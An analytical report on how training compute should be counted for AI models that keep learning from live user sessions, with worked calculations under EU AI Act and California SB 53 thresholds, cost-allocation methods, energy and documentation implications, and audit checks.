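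SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification. All later training counts towards the total, but not every update requires a report. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to require one. These companies can therefore set their own test for a series of small updates, provided they publish it.

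The first report could be the hardest to time. If live updates take a model past 10²⁶ operations, the first checkpoint over that threshold is presumably a new frontier model, and the report is due by the time the developer releases that checkpoint. With a five-hour update cycle, the developer would need to use its running total of operations to predict the crossing.

The statute provides for a yearly review that could clarify some of these points. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply to them, how simple that is to work out, and whether outsiders can check it. All three criteria are hard to meet for a model that keeps learning from its users.

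### New York and Illinois

SB 53's wording settles the matter only for California. A developer can't assume that New York's RAISE Act, which the state has since amended, or Illinois's SB 315 counts compute in the same way. The state laws have differed on other points. Future of Privacy Forum noted that the RAISE Act, as then proposed, had a narrower standard for harm than SB 53, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

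A developer applying either statute to a live service should check whether the statute's definition of a covered model adds later training to the original run, as California's does. A definition that refers only to compute used to "train" a model would leave more room to argue that the total is fixed at release. The developer should also check for a cost threshold, which would raise the same problem of dividing one forward pass between two uses, because serving costs money whether or not it counts as training.

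### Amendments and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, such as those companies use in recruitment, and added new prohibitions. The provisions on general-purpose models continue to apply as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). None of the changes the article describes concerns how developers count training compute.

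The Commission has been able to fine model developers since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms. It first used its investigatory powers on 29 August, when the AI Office sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. As described, neither set covered training compute.

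According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about recent safety incidents and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor. There is no public sign that the Commission or California has ruled on compute used after release or brought a case about it.

A technical standard is unlikely to fill the gap soon. As of October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write one for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date.

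The debate in Brussels has been about the size of the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, when the threshold had not changed, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass it within months.

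The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than amending the law. A higher threshold would give live services more time before their totals reached it. Developers would still have to decide whether to count the noon pass.

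## Calculating the split for one service

How much the noon pass matters depends on the share of traffic that a service trains on. No company has published the figures needed to calculate this for a real service, so the following calculation uses a hypothetical one.

Suppose a developer trains an assistant with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual approximation, slightly less than the EU's threshold for systemic risk. After release, the assistant processes a trillion tokens a day, counting both users' text and its replies. The developer collects 20 per cent of this traffic as candidates for training and runs one update pass over a tenth of the candidates, or 2 per cent of the traffic.

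After t days, the training total is

C = 9 × 10²⁴ + t × T × N × (2s + 6f)

T is the number of tokens served per day, N is the number of active parameters, f is the share of tokens the developer trains on, and s is the share of tokens whose serving passes count as training compute. All the counting rules except those that stop at release include the update passes, so they have the same 6f term and differ only in s.

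In this example T × N is 10²³. The update passes add 6 × 0.02 × 10²³ FLOP a day, or 1.2 × 10²².

| What counts after release | s | FLOP added per day | Days to 10²⁵ | Total after 365 days | Days for a downstream modifier to reach a third of 9 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update passes only | 0 | 1.2 × 10²² | 83 | 1.34 × 10²⁵ | 250 |
| Also half of each shared serving pass | 0.01 | 1.4 × 10²² | 71 | 1.41 × 10²⁵ | 214 |
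| Also all of each shared serving pass | 0.02 | 1.6 × 10²² | 63 | 1.48 × 10²⁵ | 188 |
| Also the serving passes for all candidates | 0.2 | 5.2 × 10²² | 19 | 2.80 × 10²⁵ | 58 |
| Also all other serving passes | 1 | 2.12 × 10²³ | under 5 | 8.64 × 10²⁵ | 14 |
| Nothing | – | 0 | never | 9 × 10²⁴ | – |

A shared serving pass is one that answered a user and also produced a session on which the developer later trained.

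Counting only update passes matches the Commission's measure for ordinary models. Under the better reading of the Commission's systemic-risk measure, each shared pass also counts in full. The same is true under Erben and colleagues' test if the sessions are on-policy. The row for all candidates applies if unused sessions are rejected samples. The row for all serving passes follows the rule that Caputo discusses. The total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ if "prior to deployment" means counting ends at the first release. No published rule counts half of a shared pass, but one method of dividing costs gives that result.

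The last column shows how long another company would take to reach the one-third limit if it ran the same service on these weights. Since the original model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission's narrower measure probably applies to the modifier, which would give it 250 days. By then the original and added compute would total 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A modifier that couldn't estimate the original compute would have a limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP and would reach it on the third day.

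### Why discarded sessions matter more than shared passes

If the developer trains once on each token, counting the shared serving pass adds at most a third to the compute for updates (2N on top of 6N). If the disputed noon pass counts, this model therefore reaches 10²⁵ FLOP on day 63 instead of day 83.

The developer discards nine candidates for every one it trains on. Serving those nine takes 18N per trained token, three times as much as the update pass. Serving all candidates takes more compute than the update passes whenever the developer collects more than three times as many tokens as it trains on, which a selective developer will easily do. In the example, discarded sessions make up 69 per cent of the compute added each day if all candidates count.

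After a year, the total with all shared passes is 11 per cent higher than the total with update passes alone. That is within the European Commission's 30 per cent margin of error, so on a literal reading the developer could leave out the shared passes and still report an acceptable figure. It couldn't leave out the discarded candidates, if they count, because they would nearly double the total.

The 20 per cent limit that Erben and colleagues propose on untracked activities has a similar effect. The shared serving passes in this example would stay below it for about six years if the developer left nothing else out and the regulator didn't ask about the passes.

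The table omits the compute for scoring sessions. If a judge model as large as the assistant read every candidate once, it would use 4 × 10²² FLOP a day, more than three times as much as the updates. The Commission's general rule seems to include this compute, and adding it to the updates and shared passes would bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP in 18 days. A developer that scores sessions with a simple rule avoids nearly all of the scoring compute.

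### Changing the assumptions

The number of days also depends on how close the model was to the threshold at release. If pre-training had used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take five times as long under each rule. The ratios between these times wouldn't change, because they depend only on what the developer does with the traffic.

If the model makes k training passes over the same sessions, the bracket in the formula becomes (2s + 6kf). The next table gives the number of days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP when only one assumption changes.

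| Assumption | Updates only | With shared passes | With all candidates | With all serving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 83 | 63 | 19 | 5 |
| Trains on 0.2% of traffic | 833 | 625 | 24 | 5 |
| Trains on 10% of traffic | 17 | 13 | 10 | 4 |
| Collects 5% as candidates | 83 | 63 | 45 | 5 |
| Collects 50% as candidates | 83 | 63 | 9 | 5 |
| Trains four times on each session | 21 | 19 | 11 | 4 |

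The choice of rule matters more when the developer trains on less of its traffic. If it trains on 0.2 per cent, it uses one candidate in a hundred, and counting all candidates makes the daily figure 34 times as large as counting updates alone. Counting all candidates would take the model's total past 10²⁵ within a month, even though the model learns very little from this service. This is a strong reason not to treat unused replies to customers as rejected samples.

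The size of the candidate pool matters only under the rule that counts it. A developer could reduce its total under that rule by choosing sessions at random before looking at any of them, because sessions it never examined would hardly count as rejected samples. If it collected everything and filtered later, as companies often do with logs, it would add 13 times as much compute to its total each day, even though it could train on the same number of tokens either way.

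Repeated training makes the shared serving pass less important, because it happens once while the update pass happens k times. With four update passes, the serving pass adds a twelfth to the compute for updates. Live learning limits k, because old sessions stop being on-policy. Training only an adapter makes the serving pass more important, because each update pass then takes slightly over 4N and the serving pass adds nearly half of that.

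### Whether a trillion tokens a day is realistic

Cursor's Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, which would add up to a trillion tokens if each request took 2,500. Using two per cent of those tokens for training is also plausible, since that is about 4 billion tokens every five hours, and Cursor starts each five-hour cycle of Composer training with billions of tokens from users.

This traffic is large for one service but small compared with that of the biggest companies. According to Google's *I/O 2026* (2026), over 375 of the company's cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year, which the hypothetical service processes every day. Google itself was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, more than a hundred times as many as the hypothetical service. Its model APIs alone handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, or a trillion in 53 minutes.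 Google's totals cover many products and models of different sizes, so they can't be used in the formula as the traffic of one model.

Traffic is unlikely to stay constant for a year. Google's monthly figure was 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024, less than a third of the hypothetical service's, and it grew about sevenfold between May 2025 and May 2026. If the hypothetical service started at a trillion tokens a day and grew steadily at that rate, its update passes alone would bring the total to 10²⁵ FLOP in 69 days, compared with 83 days for constant traffic. After a year, the total would be 2.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 1.34 × 10²⁵.

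The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, about an earlier figure, argues that published token counts mostly reflect computing effort and that token consumption grows faster than actual use. Computing effort is the right measure for estimating FLOP, but the counts may also include tokens that the servers didn't process anew.

### Dividing a joint cost

The compute used in a shared serving pass is a joint cost, meaning the cost of one operation that yields more than one product. Accountants have long had to divide such costs, and so have practitioners of life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. The life-cycle literature doesn't deal with AI compute, and the published counting rules don't use its methods, so applying those methods to a serving pass is an inference.

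The international standard for life-cycle assessment, ISO 14044, gives an order of preference. *Reviewing ISO Compliant Multifunctionality Practices in Environmental Life Cycle Modeling* (2020) sets out the steps:

1. Avoid dividing the burden, either by splitting the process into parts that each belong to one product, or by expanding the system under study to include the other products.
2. If that isn't possible, divide the burden according to how it changes when the amount of each product changes.
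3. If that isn't possible either, use another relationship, such as the economic value of the products.

Most of the compute in live learning can be assigned to either training or inference by looking at each type of pass separately. The update passes and the judge's passes count as training because they are separate jobs that the developer runs only for that purpose, while most serving passes never produce training data and so count as inference. Only the compute for serving passes that also produce training data still needs to be divided.

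Expanding the system would mean reporting one total for serving and training together, as the rule that counts all compute does. According to the same review, this doesn't work when a study needs the burden of only one product. An expanded assessment of a dairy farm, for example, covers milk and beef together and gives no figure for milk alone. A threshold on training compute requires a separate figure for training.

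It is less clear whether step 2 applies. In *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044*, Weidema (2018) recorded proposals from a group that was redrafting the standard before its work stalled. The group distinguished combined production, where a producer can change the amount of one product independently, from joint production, where the products always come in the same proportion. If the developer trains on 3 per cent of its traffic instead of 2 per cent, its update compute rises by half and its serving compute stays the same. By that test, all the serving compute should be allocated to the customers. But a serving pass produces a reply and a record of it in fixed proportion, as in joint production, where Weidema says no physical relationship can determine the split.

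The right description depends on why the service gets as much traffic as it does. If customer demand determines the traffic, training has no effect on serving compute. But a company that offers a free assistant mainly to collect sessions for training would serve far fewer users if it stopped training, so its serving compute depends on both demand and training.

Four methods of dividing the compute give different results for the hypothetical service. They all start from the compute each activity would take alone. Serving a token takes 2N FLOP. Training without customers would take 8N, because the developer would have to generate the token (2N) before training on it (6N). Doing both together also takes 8N, because the same forward pass generates the token for the customer and for training.

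| Method | Training's share per trained token | FLOP added per day | Days to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental cost | 6N | 1.2 × 10²² | 83 |
| In proportion to stand-alone costs | 6.4N | 1.28 × 10²² | 78 |
| Shapley value | 7N | 1.4 × 10²² | 71 |
| Stand-alone cost | 8N | 1.6 × 10²² | 63 |

#### Incremental cost

The incremental compute for training is the compute that training adds to an existing service, which is 8N minus 2N, or 6N. The developer can read it directly from its training job records, without guessing what it would otherwise have done. It is also a sensible basis for deciding whether live training is worth the money.

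The method's weakness is that its result depends on assuming the service came first. If the training programme came first, the developer could just as well say that serving customers adds no compute, because it would have generated the replies anyway. The method also lets a developer lower its reported training compute by having the model practise in live sessions instead of simulated ones. A token that the model generates and then trains on counts as 8N FLOP of training compute if it comes from a simulated session, but only 6N if it comes from a live one.

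#### Stand-alone cost

The stand-alone training compute is what the developer would have used to get the same training without any customers. If two developers train identical models on identical text, one from simulated sessions and one from live ones, this measure gives both the same total. That suits a threshold on training compute, because the model learns the same from a repair whether or not a programmer was waiting for it.

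This method requires estimating something that didn't happen. Analysts face a similar problem in life-cycle assessment when they credit a by-product with the environmental burden of whatever it replaces. In Weidema's example, a process yields heat for a district heating network, and the analyst subtracts the burden of the natural gas that the network no longer burns. Ekvall (1999) warned in *System Expansion and Allocation in Life Cycle Assessment* that such modelling often relies on inaccurate assumptions.

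For live sessions, the assumptions can matter a great deal. The 8N figure assumes that the laboratory would generate one attempt for each one it trains on. If it had to generate ten to get one good attempt, as the service collects ten candidates for each one it uses, the stand-alone compute would be 10 × 2N + 6N, or 26N. That gives 5.2 × 10²² FLOP a day, the same as counting all candidates. The row for all candidates is therefore correct if the developer needed that many attempts, and far too high if it could have trained on nearly any of them. A laboratory may also be unable to produce an equivalent session with any amount of compute, because Cursor found programmers so hard to simulate.

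#### Proportional shares

A proportional method divides the total compute in the ratio of some other quantity. If that quantity is the compute each activity would use alone, 8N for training and 2N for inference, training gets four fifths of the total. The shares always add up to the compute actually used, and neither activity gets more than it would have used alone. But the choice of ratio is arbitrary. Dividing only the shared pass, in proportion to the 6N that a training pass uses and the 2N that an inference pass uses, would give training 7.5N.

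Analysts usually divide by economic value when no physical relationship is available. *Market information in life cycle assessment* describes dividing by revenue or gross margin as common practice in cost accounting. Weidema gives the example of a smelter that produces copper and a small amount of gold, where an analyst divides the smelter's burdens between the two metals by market value. For an assistant, suppose customers pay $3 for a batch of tokens and the developer would pay $1 for the same sessions as training data. Training then gets a quarter of the shared pass, and its share is 6.5N per token.

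Live sessions seldom have a market price, so the developer would have to estimate one, which Weidema allows. More seriously, the training total would change with the price of the service. If the developer halved its prices, training would get 40 per cent of the shared pass and 6.8N per token, even though the model had learned nothing more.

#### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, assigns each activity the average compute it adds across every order in which the activities could start. Training adds 8N if it comes first and 6N if it comes second, so its share is 7N. Serving adds 2N if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its share is N. With two activities, this splits the shared pass in half, whatever the size of the update.

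The Shapley value treats both uses equally and its shares add up to the actual total, which makes it attractive when two departments have to share a bill. As a measure of training compute, however, it makes one model's total depend on what the developer does with another. If the developer also trains a second, smaller model on the same logged replies, the pass has three uses, each gets a third, and the first model's total falls. The Shapley value also depends on how much compute each use would have needed alone, which is uncertain. If the laboratory would have needed ten attempts, training's share rises from 7N to 16N, and the model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 31 days instead of 71.

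For a capability threshold, the stand-alone cost with one attempt per trained token is the best of these methods because it treats live and laboratory training equally. The others are designed to divide a shared cost fairly, whereas a regulator wants to know how much compute shaped the model. The choice of method matters less than deciding which serving passes belong to the joint cost. The four methods put the date between day 63 and day 83, but including the discarded candidates brings it forward to day 19.

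An order of preference like ISO's probably wouldn't make developers' figures comparable. The 2020 review examined 532 case studies and found that practitioners who claim to follow the standard apply it in different ways. Some choose a method because similar studies use it, some average several, and some take whichever gives the highest burden. Part of the disagreement comes from the use of two different approaches, both defined in Weidema's document. An attributional study divides existing burdens among products, and a consequential study estimates what would change as a result of a decision. Three quarters of the case studies published after 2004 did not state which approach they took. Incremental cost suits a consequential study, while proportional shares and the Shapley value suit an attributional one.

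### Double counting

A developer that publishes both a training total and an inference total has to make sure that they don't overlap. The hypothetical service uses 2.12 × 10²³ FLOP a day, of which 2 × 10²³ goes to serving. If the developer counts all candidates as training, it reports 5.2 × 10²² FLOP for training. Adding the full serving figure gives 2.52 × 10²³, which is 19 per cent more than the chips performed. Stand-alone costs always overlap in this way. Incremental costs leave out the shared pass, because each total includes only the compute that one activity adds to the other.

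Such an overlap isn't a problem for a threshold on training compute, because nobody adds serving compute to the training figure. But it would distort any total of a whole company's or country's compute.

The chips run the forward pass at five o'clock in addition to the one at noon, so a rule that includes both doesn't double count and correctly gives 8N per token.

Other errors come from adding up the wrong records:

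- The candidates already include the sessions selected for training. The value of s is therefore 0.2, and adding the selected 2 per cent again would make it 0.22.
- Each checkpoint's total contains the total of the one before. A developer that added up the totals of 1,750 checkpoints in a year would count the original pre-training 1,750 times. Erben and colleagues make the same point about merged models and recommend counting a shared base model once.
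- Two models can learn from the same session. Each model's total may include the serving pass, but a figure for both models together should include it only once.

Measuring by chip-hours makes these errors harder to avoid. This method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation. Erben and colleagues note that when several processes share a chip, the developer can't measure each one's utilisation separately. A developer that serves customers and trains on the same chips would get a figure close to the row for all serving passes. If it listed those chips in both its serving and training records, it would count their work twice. It can avoid this by keeping separate chips for training or by multiplying tokens by parameters, as in the formula. Erben and colleagues say that using separate chips may slow communication between machines.

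### Cached tokens

The formula assumes that the model processes every served token from scratch, which is often untrue in long conversations. An assistant's software usually sends the whole conversation to the server with each new message. The server can cache the results that attention needs from earlier tokens and run a forward pass only on the new ones. Usage records may still list the earlier tokens as input.

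Suppose the programmer and her assistant exchange ten messages and replies, each pair adding 2,000 tokens. The first request and reply involve 2,000 tokens, the next 4,000, and the last 20,000, so the usage records show 110,000 tokens in total. With a perfect cache, the server processes only 20,000 of them afresh. Multiplying the recorded tokens by 2N would overstate the serving compute by a factor of 5.5. (Attention still has to read the cached results, but the 2N approximation leaves that work out anyway.)

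Caching reduces the serving compute without changing what the model learns. If 60 per cent of the hypothetical service's trillion tokens came from a cache, serving would take 8 × 10²² FLOP a day instead of 2 × 10²³. If all serving passes were counted, the model would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 11 days rather than 5. The update compute would stay the same, as long as the developer measured it from the training batches and not as a percentage of recorded traffic.

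The training program can't use the server's cache, so it has to process the text again. If it processes the ten-message conversation as one text, the update pass covers 20,000 tokens, and serving adds the usual third to the update's compute. Some programs make a separate training example from each reply, with the earlier conversation in front of it. The update passes then cover 110,000 tokens, and the 20,000 tokens of fresh serving add only 6 per cent.

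Caches also expire. If the programmer comes back the next morning, the server may have to process her whole conversation again, which counts as fresh serving compute. A developer therefore needs to record how many tokens the server actually computed for each request, because the text of the conversation usually isn't enough to work this out later.

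## What to disclose and how it can be checked

Developers don't have to publish the figures needed to divide their compute. But in the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, except providers of some free and open-source models without systemic risk. According to Erben and colleagues, the contents listed in Annex XI of the AI Act include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption".

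The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) adds units and levels of precision. Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign it agree to document everything listed in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, though they don't have to use the form itself. These are the fields that matter for dividing compute:

| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
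|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 3–6 months | – |
| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | Same | – |
| Inference compute for a benchmark task | FLOP, to two significant figures | Same | – |
| How the developer measured compute and energy | Yes | Yes | – |
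| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Office and the national authorities see this information only if the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information but doesn't require publication.

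A downstream modifier needs the original training compute to work out its one-third limit, but under the form it receives neither that figure nor the number of training tokens. It can request further information, and signatories promise to provide whatever a company building on their model needs to comply with the Act, normally within 14 days.

The form has no field for the total compute used to serve customers. Its inference field covers one benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For the 100-billion-parameter assistant from the earlier calculation, that task takes 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, whether the assistant has a thousand users or a hundred million. The Commission chose a benchmark because the energy used for inference depends on more than the model. A benchmark can be used to compare the efficiency of two models, but it doesn't measure how much serving a developer did or how much of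 that serving produced training data.

The field for data sources has separate boxes for user data and for private synthetic data created by the developer. In the noon example, the programmer's request is user data, and the assistant's repair is arguably synthetic data. Ticking a box doesn't change the compute total, but if a developer described such replies as synthetic data, the AI Office could ask why the developer's training total left out the passes that generated them.

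### Updating the form after release

Developers have to keep the documentation current for as long as the model is in use, according to the European Commission's guidelines. Signatories of the Code must revise it after "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model. Neither text specifies how often a service with a five-hour cycle should do this. Filling in a new form every cycle would produce about 1,750 a year, which is too many to be useful.

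One workable schedule is to revise the form whenever total compute, rounded to two significant figures, changes. If only update passes count, the hypothetical assistant starts at 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gains another 0.1 × 10²⁴ about every eight days. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the rounding step is ten times larger, so the rounded figure changes every 83 days.

Signatories must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model first went on the market. This rule suits a model that changes little after release. But the Commission treats all of a developer's checkpoints as one model, so the ten years start when the first checkpoint goes on the market. If a developer keeps updating a live model, it could discard the documentation from the ninth year after keeping it for just one year.

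The form also requires evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. For a downloadable model, this could be a hash, which is a short code computed from the weights that changes if any weight changes. For an online service, a web address is enough, but the address can stay the same while the model changes several times a day. Recording a hash for every checkpoint would distinguish these versions with almost no extra work.

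### Energy per request and the training footprint

Any published figure for the energy used per request or for training depends on the same division of compute. Suppose the hypothetical service runs on chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an NVIDIA H100. Training achieves 40 per cent of the peak, within the usual range of 20 to 60 per cent that Erben and colleagues give, while serving achieves only 10 per cent. Each chip draws one kilowatt including cooling, and the average request takes 2,000 tokens.

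On these assumptions, pre-training used 6,250 megawatt-hours (MWh). Serving takes about 23,100 chips and 556 MWh a day, and the update passes take about 350 chips and 8 MWh a day.

| What counts as training after release | Training energy after one year (MWh) | Energy per request (watt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6,250 | 1.13 |
| Update passes | 9,290 | 1.11 |
| Also shared serving passes | 13,350 | 1.09 |
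| Also the serving passes for all candidates | 49,850 | 0.89 |

The developer uses the same amount of electricity in every row. It could report a fifth less energy per request by assigning all candidate sessions to training, or a small training footprint by assigning them to serving.

The division affects energy much more than FLOP. Counting the shared passes adds a third to the FLOP for live training but more than doubles its energy, because each operation takes four times as much chip time in serving as in training. Real chips draw less power when they do less arithmetic, so the actual difference would be smaller. A developer that converted all its training FLOP into energy at one rate would therefore underestimate the energy of any serving passes it included.

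Both figures can also omit the energy used for updates if the training footprint ends at release and the figure per request covers only the chips that answer users. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) uses "training" and "pre-training" interchangeably, which shows how easily a training footprint can come to mean pre-training alone.

The EU has not yet settled on a method for measuring energy use. Euronews (2024) quoted a legal officer at the AI Office as saying that the Office asks developers to track the energy used in training as a starting point. Another official said that the Commission could put a method into a delegated act once it had one. In 2026 the Commission consulted on how to measure energy across training and inference, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. It was also considering an energy label for models, although MLex's *AI model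 providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reported that the AI Act gives it no legal basis for one.

Standards that cover both training and inference already exist or are in preparation. An overview by the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists a method from two telecommunications standards bodies, the ITU and ETSI, for assessing an AI system over its full life cycle, and a framework from the engineering association IEEE. Such standards still need a rule for passes that belong to both stages. The telecommunications company Orange says on its research blog that sharing resources between training and inference makes it harder to measure the impact of any one system.

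### Research spending or cost of revenue

A similar choice affects company accounts. Companies generally report the cost of serving paying customers under cost of revenue and the cost of developing new models under research and development. Gross margin, which investors watch closely, is the share of revenue left after subtracting only the cost of revenue.

If the hypothetical service rents its chips for $2 an hour, serving costs about $1.1 million a day. With revenue of $2 million a day and no other costs of revenue, its gross margin is 44 per cent. If the company treats the candidate sessions as research, a fifth of the serving cost moves out of cost of revenue and the gross margin rises to 56 per cent. Its operating profit stays the same, because research costs are subtracted from that too.

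The company therefore has a reason to describe serving as research in its accounts, but as ordinary service when it reports to a regulator that counts training compute. Both descriptions could be legitimate, since accounting rules and the AI Act have different purposes. But a company that told investors it ran a free assistant mainly to improve its models would find it harder to argue that the assistant's replies were unconnected with training. The documentation form has no field for costs, so the AI Office would have to use the published accounts to compare the two descriptions.

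An energy figure, a compute total or a gross margin for such a service is hard to interpret unless the company states which passes it assigned to training. A one-sentence footnote would often be enough.

### A record that works under any counting rule

None of the published rules prescribes a record that separates the different uses of a forward pass. The record suggested below is meant to let a developer log each operation once and calculate the total under any rule later. The figures are for the hypothetical service, and the last four rows cover one five-hour cycle.

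| Entry | What it contains | FLOP in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The original large run | 9 × 10²⁴, once |
| Later offline training | Tuning, simulated sessions and private synthetic data | None |
| Update passes on deployment data | Forward and backward passes over selected sessions | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| Serving passes whose outputs were trained on | The original passes for those sessions | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |
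| Discarded candidates | Serving passes for sessions collected but not used | 7.5 × 10²¹ |
| All other serving | Everything else the servers computed for users | 3.3 × 10²² |

Each entry lists its date and the checkpoint it belongs to. The date lets readers who take "prior to deployment" to mean before first release stop the count there. Entries for serving passes that led to training need two checkpoints, the one that generated the reply and the one that learned from it.

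The entry for offline training should give separate figures for generating data and for updating weights, because the Commission's narrower measure probably includes only the updates. The entry for update passes should have a separate line for the passes of any model that scored the sessions. The record should also keep checkpoints that failed their tests, marked as unreleased, and updates that the system deleted after a single request.

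A session's entry can change long after the session has been served. The noon exchange starts under "all other serving", moves to "discarded candidates" when the developer collects it, and moves again at five o'clock when the developer trains on it. If the developer stores the session and uses it a year later, last year's totals change. The developer should log each move as a new line, leave the old line in place, and give the calculation date for any total it reports.

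### Estimating compute from the chips or from the model

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate the FLOP for each entry. The hardware-based method uses the formula

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H a chip's peak speed and U its average utilisation, the share of peak speed it achieves. If the number of chips changes, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

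In one of the Commission's examples, an image-generation model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100 chips. With a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip and 50 per cent utilisation, the total is about 10²³ FLOP. The utilisation figure is an assumption, and if the chips actually achieved 30 per cent, the true total would be 40 per cent lower.

The architecture-based method counts operations from the model's design. For most language models, this means using the usual formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model makes 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so D is about 10 trillion.

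The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error for both methods because precise figures can be hard to get, especially before training ends, but it expects developers to document their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty. A developer that relies on the margin to leave out the shared serving passes should therefore list the omission among its assumptions, where the AI Office could find it.

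Even careful estimates can disagree by more than the margin. Erben and colleagues cite research in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two, and they suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That test could easily fail to detect which counting rule was used, since even counting all candidates only about doubles the hypothetical service's total after a year.

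For regulation, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method, because it is simple and reveals little about how a company trains its models. They acknowledge that this method can't separate one technique from another, especially on shared chips, where developers can't measure each process's utilisation.

Number formats add to the problem because a chip that trains with 16-bit numbers may serve with 8-bit ones, which roughly doubles its peak speed. Erben and colleagues would apply the higher peak to everything on a shared chip and accept that the result may be too high.

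For the hypothetical service, the error could be much larger than that. An inspector who knew only that it had about 23,500 chips, and assumed a typical training utilisation of 40 per cent, would estimate 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP a day. The chips perform 2.1 × 10²³, and the updates account for only 1.2 × 10²² of that. A live service therefore needs the architecture-based method to divide its compute, with the hardware-based method as a check on the total.

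### Recognising training from the outside

An inspector who didn't trust the developer's logs might try to recognise training from how the chips behave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews research on this, including machine learning classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The classifiers used measurements such as power draw, network traffic, memory traffic and how busy the processor cores were.

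That figure comes from experiments that separated AI training from other computing work when nobody was trying to hide the training. Ansari says that researchers have not systematically tested classifiers against deliberate evasion, and that accuracy falls when a company spreads its training over several cloud providers. Power consumption alone can't distinguish AI training from work such as climate simulation, and no published study gives a false alarm rate for detecting training this way.

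Live training and serving probably leave different traces. A training update keeps its chips busy with arithmetic and exchanges gradients between them, while serving spends more of its time reading memory, and its load rises and falls with the number of users. When both run on the same chips, their measurements mix, and there seems to be no published figure for how accurately they can then be separated.

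Even a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy would not be good enough for the hypothetical service, where updates take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip-hours. If it correctly labelled 95 per cent of both training and serving hours, then out of every 100 chip-hours it would correctly label 1.4 as training and mislabel 4.9 serving hours as training. Its estimate of training time would be about four times the true figure.

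Cruder signs would not reveal the updates. Erben and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could recognise a large training run when a customer has tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, but the update job here needs only about 350 chips.

Better instruments could help with part of this. Ansari notes that H100 chips already contain counters for FLOP and memory traffic. But the counters were built for finding faults, and the chips' own control software can access them, so a dishonest operator might tamper with them. Secure versions would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even a perfect counter couldn't identify the noon pass as training, because the developer chose the session later. A classifier would probably also mistake a laboratory's practice attempts for serving.

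### What an auditor could compare

Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to verify them. An auditor can still make false figures harder to sustain by comparing records that a company keeps for different purposes.

*Token logs and cluster hours.* The auditor multiplies the tokens computed by 2N to get the serving FLOP, then adds the FLOP used in update passes. Dividing this total by what the chips could have done at peak speed in the reported hours gives their average utilisation, about 10 per cent in the example. If a developer had left out most of its tokens, this figure would be implausibly low. Bills from a cloud provider can confirm the chip-hours. They are weaker evidence when the developer and provider belong to the same company, and Erben and colleagues add that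 a developer could split its work between several providers.

*Checkpoint history and training batches.* With 1,750 checkpoints a year and about 4.2 billion training tokens for each, the updates should total 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A gap in the sequence of hashes would reveal a missing checkpoint.

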